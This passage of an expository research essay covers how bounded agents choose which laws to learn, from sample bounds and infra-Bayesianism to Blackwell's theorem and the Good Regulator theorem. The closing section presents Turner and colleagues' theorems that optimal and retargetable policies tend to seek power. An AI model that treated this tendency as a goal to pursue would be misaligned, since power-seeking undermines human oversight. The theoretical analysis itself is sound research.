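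Weak laws are also less useful. With a payoff of 4, a sign that is right 60% of the time adds 0.4 a day, while one that is right 51% of the time adds only 0.04 and takes a hundred times as long to detect. If the gardener works her plot for 2,500 days, she cannot reliably detect a margin much below 0.02, even with complete records. Laws about rare events take longer still. The first frost of the winter gives her one observation a year, so she would need a century to detect a margin of 0.1 in a law about it.

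Testing many laws on the same data costs much less than testing a weak one. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. It guarantees that an agent's estimates of the success rates of *M* laws are all within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an accuracy of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, this comes to 185 observations for one law, 530 for a thousand laws and 876 for a million. Russell and Subramanian use bounds of this kind for agents that learn their own decision rules. There are at most 2ᵏ rules of *k* bits, so each extra bit adds only a fixed number to the observations needed. Limited data therefore restrict the number of laws an agent can consider much less than they restrict how weak a law it can find. But the formula assumes that every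 observation tests every law, and this is often false for an agent that sees only the results of its own actions.

### Why finite data lead to simple theories

Physicists can often describe large-scale behaviour accurately without knowing the underlying details. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta et al., 2013) attributes this to a hierarchy in which a few combinations of a model's parameters strongly affect what an observer can measure at a large scale, and the others have less and less effect. The paper reports the same hierarchy in many-parameter models from other sciences. *Invariance before structure* (2026), which applies the idea to neural networks, calls the influential combinations "stiff". It distinguishes this compression of parameters from a compression of states, in which a coarse description of a system's state predicts the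 future better than the fine details do.

Seeds blown along a path show how parameters stop mattering. Suppose each gust moves a seed by anything from three metres back to three metres forward, in whole metres, with a fixed probability for each of the seven distances. An observer who watches single gusts can learn all seven probabilities, but one who sees only where the seeds lie after thousands of gusts finds a bell curve. Its centre depends on the average move and its width on how much the moves vary. Any other feature of the probabilities, such as a lean to one side, has an effect on the curve's shape that shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of gusts. By the 1/*g*² rule, the number of seeds needed to detect that effect grows in proportion to the number of gusts. As the gusts accumulate, an observer with a fixed supply of seeds will therefore be able to learn only the average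 and the spread. She loses little, because these two numbers are enough to predict where the next seeds will lie.

Mattingly and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, reach simple theories from another direction. They ask which prior, or set of starting probabilities for the parameters θ, lets an experimenter expect to learn the most from data *X*:

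$$p_\star(\theta)=\arg\max_{p(\theta)}\ \mathbb{I}(X;\Theta)$$

When the amount of data is finite and fixed in advance, the best prior gives weight to only part of the parameter space, which amounts to choosing a simpler model. Take a coin of unknown bias. For a single toss, the best prior puts half its weight on a coin that always lands heads and half on one that never does. The toss supplies one bit about the coin, compared with 0.28 bits for a prior that treats every bias as equally likely. For two tosses, the best prior adds a third possibility, a fair coin, with a weight of about 12%, and more tosses justify finer distinctions.

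In Mattingly and colleagues' account, a theory leaves out any distinction that the data cannot resolve, so they can justify simple models without the usual argument that complicated ones fit the noise. A strict Bayesian would object that a prior should express what the agent believes, and that its beliefs about a coin should not depend on how often it plans to toss it. Their prior also ignores the agent's goals. It favours whatever the data can settle, so a vegetable grower who adopted it might learn a great deal about insects, whether or not that helped to grow vegetables.

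### Storing laws instead of whole worlds

An agent with plenty of data still has to store its hypotheses while it tests them. *Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent that can hold only a limited number of explicit hypotheses at once. Each is a law that predicts only some features of the environment. Formally, a law takes the history so far and an action, and returns a list of features with a special symbol in place of any it does not predict.

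Suppose an environment has six features and the agent has ten candidate laws for each, so it has to store 60 laws. The agent can combine these, one law per feature, into 10⁶ complete environments. An agent that treated each environment as a separate hypothesis would have to store all of them.

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, show that the agent also makes fewer mistakes. Their optimistic agent combines laws that have not yet been contradicted into the environment where it could get the most reward, and follows the best policy for that environment until an observation contradicts it. As long as the predictions hold, the agent is doing as well as it could in any environment it considers possible, and if they fail, at least one law was false. The proof allows the agent to combine only laws that never contradict each other.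 A law that belongs to the true environment is then never wrong, so the agent can permanently discard a law after a single failure.

An error, in their sense, is a step at which the agent can expect to earn at least ε less from then on than it could with the best policy. Future rewards count for less by a factor γ per step. With |𝒯| laws, of which at least *l* are needed to describe a complete environment, the bound is

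$$\text{errors}\ \le\ (|\mathcal{T}|-l)\cdot\frac{-\ln\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)}{1-\gamma}$$

The first factor limits the number of contradictions. Each contradiction eliminates at least one of the 60 laws and six must remain, so there are at most 54. The second factor is the maximum number of steps from an error to the contradiction that exposes it. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is about 46, so the agent makes at most about 2,500 errors. If each hypothesis were a whole environment, a contradiction might eliminate only one of them. There could then be 999,999 contradictions, and the bound would be about 46 million errors. The agent in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, had whole environments as its hypotheses.

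The gain depends on the environment. If no law can predict one feature without describing all the others, each law describes a whole environment and the two bounds coincide. The saving also does not automatically extend to computation, because the agent must still find the best of up to a million combinations of laws. As Sunehag and Hutter point out, the agent can choose the laws for its next prediction and its next action together, as a single planning problem, but planning is still hard.

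Optimism also affects which laws the agent learns. If one option is certain to give a reward between 0.7 and 0.8 and another between 0 and 0.3, an optimistic agent never tries the second, so it never learns which laws govern it. The agent can therefore keep believing a false law about that option forever without losing any reward. Sunehag and Hutter contrast this with MERL, an agent that explores where its hypotheses differ most in the future reward they predict, and so eliminates false environments whether or not this is useful. Their own agent tests the laws that are relevant to its best prospects, without first calculating the value of each law.

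The bounds hold only if the laws are deterministic and the true environment is one of the possible combinations. When outcomes are random, no single observation refutes a hypothesis. For whole environments in that setting, Sunehag and Hutter prove a bound that grows roughly as *M*/ε², where *M* is the number of environments, and only for an agent that cares about its immediate reward. The 1/ε² factor again arises because each observation is weak evidence. The bounds also count errors relative to the best the agent can still do, so an agent that destroys itself makes no further errors. If one action leads to permanent reward and another to permanent misery, and nothing indicates which is which, no agent can guarantee a good outcome.

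### Where new laws come from

A fixed list of 60 laws leaves out the gardener who has never considered that bird calls might mean something. In the 2013 paper, Sunehag and Hutter let the list grow. A random process proposes new laws, and the chance that it proposes a given law is the probability that the agent considers the law multiplied by the probability that the law is true in light of the evidence. Ideally, the agent considers a law τ with probability

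$$2^{-K(\tau\mid s_1,\ldots,s_n)}$$

where *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces τ when it is given the earlier proposals *s*₁ to *sₙ*. Simple laws therefore tend to come first, and a law that resembles an earlier one counts as simpler than it otherwise would. If the agent has already considered that dark clouds bring rain, it is more likely to consider that dark clouds bring hail. No program can compute *K* in general, so a real agent would need a substitute.

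The number of laws proposed so far limits the number of contradictions, so an agent that adds laws slowly makes few errors once it has the true ones, but takes longer to get them. In the meantime, it may keep a useful false law that nothing has contradicted. The formula also implies that early proposals influence later ones, so two agents with the same goal and memory could build different sets of laws just because they started in different places.

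An agent can predict some features of its environment with deterministic laws and use correlations to fill in the features those laws leave open. Sunehag and Hutter imagine an agent that walks from its office to the kitchen for coffee. A deterministic law predicts that the walk ends at the coffee machine, and if the agent ends up on the street, the law is refuted and the agent can discard it. The probability of a crowd at the machine depends on whether it is after five on a Friday. Only failures of the deterministic predictions count as contradictions. In their 2013 paper, Sunehag and Hutter assume that the features and their correlations are already known, which they admit is unrealistic.

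### Partial models and worst-case reasoning

Sunehag and Hutter's laws are partial, but the agent combines them into complete descriptions of its environment, and the proofs assume that one of these descriptions is true. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel dropped this assumption in infra-Bayesianism, a framework they began publishing in 2020. It lets an agent learn one property of its environment without describing the rest.

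An environment might produce an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern too complex for the agent to compute. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible sequence, so it has to predict the odd bits too. As Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), an agent can work only with probability distributions simple enough for it to compute, so a Bayesian agent is certain from the start that the whole world is that simple. Treating the odd bits as coin tosses does not avoid this problem, because that is also a definite claim about them, and it is false if they depend on the agent's guesses. Averaging over all the possibilities does not avoid it either, because the average is again a single distribution. In a second interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she added a technical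 objection to averaging that concerns infinite-dimensional spaces.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is instead a set of probability distributions. For the law about even bits, the set contains every distribution that gives probability 1 to the even bits being 0, whatever it implies about the odd ones. The set is convex, which means that any weighted average of its members also belongs to it. The agent gives each hypothesis *h* a prior weight *w*(*h*) and chooses the policy π that maximises

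$$\sum_h w(h)\,\min_{\mu\in h}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]$$

where *U* is its payoff. Within each hypothesis, the agent assumes the worst distribution μ. Across hypotheses, it takes an average in the ordinary Bayesian way. If the environment belongs to one of the sets, the agent can learn this and exploit it.

For example, suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, 0 for a wrong guess, and 0.3 if it declines to guess. It can guarantee itself 1 on every even bit. On the odd bits, every guess would be wrong in the worst case, so it declines and takes 0.3. Its guaranteed average is 0.65 per bit. If the odd bits behave like coin tosses, the agent could have averaged 0.75 by guessing, which is 0.1 more. If every odd bit is 1, it could have averaged 1 by guessing 1 each time, which is 0.35 more.

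An agent with a private coin could do better by tossing it for each guess. It would then be right half the time on average, no matter how the odd bits were fixed in advance. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's username) and Vanessa, does not allow this, because an agent inside its environment cannot assume it has a source of randomness that nothing else can read or tamper with.

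The agent is pessimistic only about what a hypothesis leaves open. If it also has a hypothesis that at least 60% of the odd bits are 1, and the observations support it, the agent will guess 1 and earn at least 0.6 on average. How cautious it remains depends on how many such partial laws it can store and test.

Worst-case reasoning complicates learning from new observations. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments it is in. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, but when the coin lands heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". An agent that always says "tails" averages at least 0.5 in either environment, while one that always names the right side averages only 0.25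 in the second. But if the coin lands heads and the agent then considers only what can still happen, both answers have a worst case of 0, and it no longer has a reason to say "tails". To stick to the better policy, it must keep a record of what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails, which uses memory that partial models were supposed to save.

Sunehag and Hutter's framework is optimistic about what the agent doesn't know, while infra-Bayesianism is pessimistic. An optimist tries an unfamiliar option because it might be the best, and so learns the laws that govern it. A pessimist needs some hypothesis under which the option does well even in the worst case. Sunehag and Hutter also consider an agent that rules out every action that could lead to disaster and is optimistic about the rest. This seems a sensible compromise where mistakes can be permanent, although it fails when every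 action might be disastrous.

### Information that an agent cannot use

More data or memory would not help an agent whose difficulty is computation. Shannon's theory of information ignores this difficulty. By Shannon's measure, an encrypted letter contains as much information about its subject as the original. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that depends on what the observer can compute. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction methods available to the observer. The usable information that *X* provides about *Y* is

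$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(Y)\big]\;-\;\min_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(Y\mid X)\big]$$

A method *f* assigns the actual outcome a probability *f*(*Y*) before seeing *X* and *f*(*Y* | *X*) afterwards. The left term is the smallest average prediction loss, in bits, that any method in 𝒱 can achieve without *X*, and the right term is the smallest it can achieve with *X*. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the measure reduces to Shannon's when 𝒱 contains every possible function.

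*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of an observer limited to linear predictors, which add up weighted inputs. Suppose it rains exactly when one of two signs, dark clouds and a falling barometer, is present without the other, and all four combinations are equally common. Together the signs determine whether it will rain, so they carry one bit of information about it. But each sign alone is uninformative, so a gardener who can only weigh the signs separately and add up the results can do no better than even odds, and the usable information for her is zero. If a neighbour raises a flag whenever exactly one sign is present, the flag gives her one bit of usable information. It adds no Shannon information, because it depends only on signs she can already see. Xu and colleagues stress that computation can create usable information,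 but not Shannon information.

This explains why the same law can be valuable to one agent and worthless to another with the same goal and data. If an agent cannot use a sign to make better predictions, the sign cannot improve its choices. The measure is in bits rather than payoffs, so it does not replace the value of information.

### Structure that a bounded observer can learn

Usable information measures how well an observer can predict. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much there is for the observer to learn. They start from the principle that the best model of some data gives the shortest total description, counting both the model and whatever the model fails to predict. They then add a time limit *T*. Among all programs *P* that run within the limit, they pick

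$$P^\star=\arg\min_{P}\Big\{\,|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]\Big\}$$

The length of this program, |*P*\*|, is the epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity") of the data. It measures the structure that an observer with that much time can find. The second term, evaluated for *P*\*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 scores low on both. A long series of fair coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes it as well as any program can.

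A pseudorandom generator is an example of a law that a bounded observer can miss entirely. The generator is a short program that stretches a random seed of, for example, 256 bits into a million bits. By Shannon's measure, the output contains only 256 bits of information, since the seed determines all of it. But cryptographers design generators so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the output from coin tosses. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to such algorithms, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to a constant. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

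AIXI, which has no limit on computation, would soon predict the sequence almost perfectly, because the program and seed behind it are short. An efficient observer without the seed gains almost nothing from further observations. So a bounded agent may be unable to learn a law even when the law is simple.

Finzi and colleagues also compared laws of equal length in an experiment with cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its own current value and its two neighbours' values. Every rule is a table of eight on-or-off entries, so it takes eight bits to write down. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

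| Rule | Type of pattern | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex | Medium | High |

The models quickly learned to predict rule 15, kept improving on rule 54 as training continued, and made no progress on rule 30. But when Finzi and colleagues applied rule 30 only eight times, a model learned to predict the last row from the first as well as possible. A model that had to recover the first row from the last remained worse than the theoretical optimum. A bounded agent may therefore be able to use a law to predict effects from causes but not to infer causes from effects.

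Nobody can search all programs that run within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. Their simpler method uses the area between a network's prediction loss curve during training and its final loss. They acknowledge that this method is not rigorous. It usually gives figures several times higher than a stricter method that takes two to ten times as long, although the two rank data sets in much the same way. Their proof that data with high epiplexity exist guarantees only that epiplexity grows slowly, with the logarithm of the length of the data. Like the prior of Mattingly and colleagues, epiplexity takes no account of goals, so a high value does not mean that the structure in the data will be useful for any particular task.

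Limits on computation can even give an agent more laws to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells changes according to a few simple rules, and groups of cells form objects that move and interact in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited computation can run the rules and doesn't need laws about these objects. A bounded observer cannot follow every cell for long, so it has reason to learn what kinds of objects there are and what happens when they collide. These laws follow from the rules but aren't stated in them, and together they can be longer than the rules. Demski and Garrabrant's high-level models of tables and chairs serve the same purpose for an agent that cannot calculate the motion of every particle.

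## When agents with different goals want the same knowledge

Suppose the gardener has to choose in winter which law to learn, but her employer doesn't tell her until spring whether to grow vegetables or fruit. Both crops are equally likely. The rain law is worth 2 to her either way. The soil law is worth 3 if she grows vegetables and nothing if she grows fruit, an average of 1.5, and the insect law also averages 1.5. If she has room for only one law, she should learn the rain law, even though she would choose a different one if she already knew which crop she would grow.

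| Crop | Room for one law | Room for two laws |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | Soil | Soil and rain |
| Fruit | Insects | Insects and rain |
| Either, at even odds | Rain | Rain and one other |

If each gardener can learn only one law, the three gardeners learn three different laws. If each can learn two, all three learn the rain law. If each can learn three, no gardener has to choose which laws to leave out.

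The best choice depends on *p*, the probability of vegetables. The soil law is worth 3*p* on average and the insect law 3(1 − *p*), so the rain law is best only when *p* is between one third and two thirds. Even then, if she learns the rain law and has to grow vegetables, she earns 1 less than she would have with the soil law.

One gardener favours a broadly useful law because she is unsure of her goal, but her uncertainty gives the two specialists no reason to agree with each other. Agreement among specialists is harder to get, but if specialists with different goals all favour one piece of knowledge over another, so does an agent that is unsure which of those goals it will have, however likely each goal is.

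### Sorting the ways the world might be

To compare agents in general, one needs a description of everything an agent could learn. Suppose again that each of the garden's laws can take two forms, so that dark clouds, for example, might mean rain or dry weather. Eight combinations are then possible. Learning about them leaves the gardener in one of a limited number of internal states, and she chooses a plan for responding to the signs on the basis of that internal state alone. An information structure φ determines which internal state she reaches under each combination *x*. Its value to an agent with goal *U* is the expected payoff from the best policy π for using it:

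$$U(\varphi)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,U\big(x,\pi(\varphi(x))\big)\,\big]$$

Capacity here means the number of internal states. A deterministic information structure sorts the combinations into groups, one for each internal state. An agent that learns only the rain law, for instance, sorts the eight combinations into two groups of four. Two agents have the same knowledge if they sort the combinations into the same groups, even if their internal states have different names.

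An agent's internal states may not match any single law. Suppose the gardener who doesn't yet know her crop has two internal states. If she learns the rain law, she expects to earn 7. But she could instead write each law's form as 0 or 1 and remember only which number occurs more often among the three. She would then guess each law correctly 75% of the time. A correct response is worth 4 for rain and, averaged over the two crops, 3 each for soil and insects, so she would expect to earn 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. With four internal states, blends like this have no advantage, and every optimal way to use the states identifies the form of the rain law exactly. Whether she learns the law that all the gardeners can use therefore depends on whether one counts her capacity in laws or in internal states.

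### Knowledge that is better for every goal

The strictest kind of agreement would be for all agents, whatever their goals, to favour one information structure over another. The statistician David Blackwell showed that this happens when the second structure is a garbling of the first, meaning that someone who receives the first's signals could produce the second's from them, perhaps by adding noise. For example, a forecast that is right 80% of the time, on wet and dry days alike, is a garbling of one that is right 90% of the time. Anyone with the better forecast can imitate the worse one by reversing it at random one time in eight.

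Blackwell's theorem states that φ is at least as good as φ′ for every goal exactly when φ′ is a garbling of φ. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gives a new proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many possible results.

The easy half of the theorem is that if φ′ is a garbling of φ, an agent never does worse with φ than with φ′, because it can garble its own signals and then act as it would have with φ′. The proof of the other half uses the set of all patterns in which an agent's actions can depend on the state of the world, given the signals it receives. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* shows directly that φ′ is a garbling of φ exactly when every pattern possible with φ′ is also possible with φ. So if φ′ is not a garbling of φ, some pattern is possible only with φ′. The patterns possible with φ form a convex set, so a flat surface separates them from that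 pattern. The numbers that define this surface can serve as payoffs, and an agent with those payoffs does better with φ′.

The theorem gives little reason to expect bounded agents to agree on which laws to learn. Knowing both the rain and soil laws is better for every goal than knowing the rain law alone, because it includes the rain law. But neither law includes the other, so the rain law is better for some goals and the soil law for others. Counting bits does not show which knowledge is more useful either, because in the garden where it usually rains, the worthless forecast carried more bits than the useful sign.

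Agreement is hardest for agents with equal capacity. For any way of sorting the combinations into *k* groups, one can define an agent that is rewarded for naming the right group. If that agent has *k* internal states, its only optimal choice is to sort the combinations that way. So if all goals are allowed, no single use of a limited capacity is best for every agent. The agents agree only that a larger structure is better than a smaller one it contains.

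Ranking more pairs of information structures requires restricting the goals. Blackwell limited the number of possible decisions, but this makes no difference when the world has only two possible states. Economists have also studied monotone problems, in which, roughly, a higher state of the world never calls for a lower action.

### What an agent must keep if its goal comes later

Another restriction is to let goals depend on only part of the environment, called the system, which the agent learns about through observations. For example, a gardener may care about leaf colour only because it gives her information about the soil.

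The best-known claim about this case is the Good Regulator theorem. A regulator acts to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to show that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated", meaning that it has the same structure as the system.

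John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) argues that Conant and Ashby proved much less than their title, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", suggests. Their regulator tries to make the outcome as predictable as possible by minimizing its entropy. If it sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. An optimal regulator's responses to a given state therefore all lead to the same outcome, and a regulator that is also simple always gives the same response to that state. In the proof, "model" means only that the regulator's response is a fixed function of the system's state.

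Wentworth notes that a device that merely copies its input would qualify. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024) uses the example of a thermostat (the regulator) that measures the changing temperature outside (the system). A thermostat can respond to each temperature in a fixed way without containing what one would ordinarily call a model of the weather. Thobani (2024) makes the same complaint in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* and concludes that the theorem is no evidence that agents need internal models. Researchers in artificial life have also built many agents that do their tasks without any apparent model.

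Wentworth repairs the theorem in two stages. In the first, the regulator sees only some observations *X* and maximises its expected payoff. Two observations that lead to the same posterior (the agent's probabilities for the system's state after the observation) then pose the same decision problem. The simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way, so it behaves as if it calculated the posterior and discarded everything else. Blackwell's earlier paper *Comparison of Experiments* contains the related result that an observer who replaces the raw data with relative likelihoods, one for each hypothesis, can do just as well in every decision problem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) also allows the outcome to be partly random even when the system's state and the regulator's response are fixed.

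But an agent that acts as if it had calculated the posterior may not have stored it. The second stage of the repair adds a delay. The agent makes its observations *X*, keeps a summary *M*, and only later receives information *Y* that identifies the game it is playing. In the garden, *X* is what the gardener sees over the winter, *M* is what she remembers, and *Y* is the crop her employer assigns in spring.

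Wentworth calls a set of games sufficiently rich if, for any two different posteriors, optimal play differs in at least one game. To play every game in such a set optimally, the agent must give different summaries to observations with different posteriors. If it also stores as little as possible, it gives the same summary to all observations with the same posterior, so summaries correspond one-to-one with posteriors.

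The choice between vegetables and fruit is not a rich set of games. A gardener who is 70% sure that dark clouds mean rain will make the same plans as one who is 80% sure, so neither needs to remember the exact figure. The difference matters if the employer might also offer a contract worth taking only when the probability is above 75%. A rich set need not include every conceivable game. For any two posteriors, one can construct a game that separates them, so an agent with ten possible posteriors needs at most 45 games, one for each pair.

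The summary itself can be an arbitrary label, such as "case 7", and need not look like a model, as long as the gardener knows which plan to follow in case 7 for each possible crop. To know this, she must take account of the probabilities that the label stands for, but that knowledge can be in her policy rather than in the summary. So only the agent as a whole has to reflect the posterior.

Wentworth's result shows that if an agent has one internal state for each distinct posterior, sorting observations by their posteriors is optimal for every goal that concerns the system. An agent with fewer states has to lump together two observations with different posteriors, which will make it do worse under some goal. Which observations are best to lump together depends on the goal, so the theorem does not determine what a smaller agent should leave out.

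### Different goals in the same world

So far, a goal could assign a value to any combination of state and action. This makes disagreement easy, because for any distinction, someone can invent an agent that cares about it. Real agents in the same environment have more in common. A gardener who wants beans and one who wants plums both have to water their plants, though neither values watering for its own sake.

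Suppose goals depend only on outcomes, and the world determines which outcome follows from each action under each combination of laws. Then φ is at least as good as φ′ for every goal exactly when an agent with φ can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could bring about with φ′. Different actions can now lead to the same outcome, so φ may be better for every goal even if it does not contain the information in φ′, because it gives the agent another way to bring about the same outcomes.

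For example, suppose the rain law has four possible forms and the soil law has five, with all 20 combinations equally likely. A gardener can grow any of ten crops, either in open beds or in a greenhouse. In open beds, the crop succeeds 99% of the time if she suits her method to the true form of the rain law. In a greenhouse, it always succeeds if she suits her method to the true form of the soil law. If she guesses the form wrong, nothing grows. The best success rates are as follows.

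| Internal states | Relying on the rain law | Relying on the soil law |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 100% |

With four internal states, the gardener can identify every form of the rain law but only four of the five forms of the soil law. With five, she can identify all five. If she still relies mainly on the rain law, she can use the spare state to recognise one form of the soil law, which takes her from 99% to 99.2%. These figures are the same for all ten crops, so gardeners who want different crops agree that the rain law is best with four states and the soil law is best with five. Because the two laws are independent, a slightly larger agent should know nothing that the smaller one knows. More laws of the same kind would produce a longer series of switches.

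The switch makes little difference in this world, because a gardener who keeps the rain law loses less than one percentage point. An agent that learns gradually might never switch, and in other worlds that is a serious disadvantage. Suppose a correct response to a law with two forms scores 8, a correct response to a law with three forms scores 21, a wrong response loses 1,000, and doing nothing scores 0. An agent with two internal states does best to learn the first law and score 8, but with three states it should learn the second law instead and score 21. The second state adds 8 and the third adds 13, so an agent cannot assume that it should learn the most useful law first and then build on it.

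An extra internal state always helps a little, until the agent can take the best action in every situation. Suppose a safe has 32 equally likely codes and explodes if someone enters the wrong one. An agent with two internal states can't distinguish all the codes, but it can use one state to mean "the code is 00000" and the other to mean "the code is something else". It can then open the safe one time in 32.

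In a second world, agreement disappears and then returns. The rain law again has four forms, but the soil law now has ten, which makes 40 equally likely combinations. Open beds work as before. Each of the ten crops also has its own combination of laws under which a special treatment makes success certain. Under any other combination, the treatment kills the plants. These ten combinations are spread over all four forms of the rain law.

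| Internal states | Best use of them | Do the goals agree? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The form of the rain law | Yes |
| 5 to 13 | The rain law, plus the exception for the crop the gardener wants most | No |
| 14 | The rain law and all ten exceptions | Yes |

With five internal states, each gardener uses the fifth to recognise the exception for the crop they want, such as beans or plums. They agree again at 14 states because there are ten exceptions and four forms of the rain law that cover everything else. If each crop instead had an exception under every form of the rain law, all 40 combinations would be an exception for some crop, and the gardeners would disagree at every number of states from 5 to 39.

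In this world, the larger agents keep what the smaller ones know, since every optimal way of using five or more internal states identifies the form of the rain law. Their disagreement also has very little effect on their payoffs. If the crop a gardener wants is worth 1, each of the first four internal states adds 0.2475 to her expected payoff, and the fifth adds 0.00025. If each internal state also reduces her payoff by an amount between these two, every gardener will stop at four, whatever she wants to grow, so agents can agree even where their preferences differ.

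Both worlds were easy to build because a few laws control every outcome. A world where the agents want different knowledge is just as easy to build, by making each crop depend on its own law. The examples prove that agents with different goals can want the same knowledge at a capacity far too small for a full model of their environment, and that adding a single internal state can change this. They don't show how often real environments resemble these worlds. The description of the agent also has no measure of similarity between information structures, so agents that share nine tenths of their knowledge count as disagreeing, and it ignores the effort of learning a law or calculating with it.

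### What most goals favour

Agreement among all goals is a demanding standard. A weaker one is agreement among most goals, but a simple majority vote does not always give a ranking. Suppose three gardeners value three pieces of knowledge as follows.

| | Rain | Soil | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gardener | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second gardener | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third gardener | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two of the three rank rain above soil, two rank soil above insects, and two rank insects above rain. Such cycles can occur even when the goals are spread evenly over every way of assigning a given set of values to the outcomes. Ranking information structures by their average payoff across goals, or by their probability of being the best one available, avoids these cycles.

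Both measures require a probability distribution over goals. Suppose the distribution is symmetric, meaning that reshuffling which outcomes have which values doesn't change a goal's probability. Suppose also that some reshuffling of the outcomes turns everything an agent can achieve with φ′ into something it can achieve with φ. Then φ has at least as high an average payoff as φ′. To prove this, pair each goal with its reshuffled version, which is equally likely. The payoff of φ under the reshuffled goal is at least as high as the payoff of φ′ under the original. For the same reason, φ is at least as likely as φ′ to be the best choice, provided that the list of available information structures is symmetric too.

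Suppose knowing the soil law would let a gardener grow any one of three crops, and knowing the insect law would let her grow either of two others. Neither set contains the other, so which law is more useful depends on her goal. But there are 120 ways to assign five different values to the five crops, and the most valuable crop is one of the soil law's three in 72 of them and one of the insect law's two in the other 48. If each crop's value is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the best of three crops is worth 3/4 on average and the best of two is worth 2/3.

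The advantage can be larger. If the insect law makes only one crop possible and the soil law makes any of three others possible, the soil law gives the gardener three separate copies of what the insect law gives her. Goals that make the soil law best and the insect law not are then at least three times as likely as goals that do the reverse. This comparison leaves out goals for which the two laws are equally good. If the gardener doesn't care what she grows, both laws are best, and the ratio doesn't help us predict which one she will learn.

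These results have the same form as a set of theorems about power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked whether agents with many different goals would tend to seek power, which they define as the ability to achieve a range of goals. With rewards *R* drawn from some distribution, the power of a state *s* is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

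where *V*\* is the total discounted reward that the best policy can expect from *s*. They subtract the reward at *s* itself because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average value of the better of two draws.

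Turner and colleagues compare the power of two states under every reshuffled version of a reward function. They prove that if the options at one state include a relabelled copy of the options at the other, the state with more options has greater power under at least as many versions as the other state does. Under a further condition on which states each action leads to, moving towards the larger set of options is also optimal for at least as many versions as moving towards the smaller set.

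Choosing what to learn fits this pattern if one models the agent as first choosing an information structure and then choosing a policy for using it. Knowledge that makes more outcomes attainable leads to a state with more power, so most goals favour it in the same sense that they favour keeping options open. The soil law, with its three crops, corresponds to a power of 3/4.

The original theorems concern optimal behaviour in a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, but no bounded agent behaves optimally in practice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends them to non-optimal agents whose choices change in the right way when a parameter, such as the goal, changes. In one example, a rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses option A if the number is 1 and option B otherwise. The rule does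 not optimise anything, but it chooses B for five of the six numbers. The result does not cover an agent that always chooses A, and it would not cover a gardener who learns the insect law out of habit, whatever she intends to grow.

### Whether counting goals is informative

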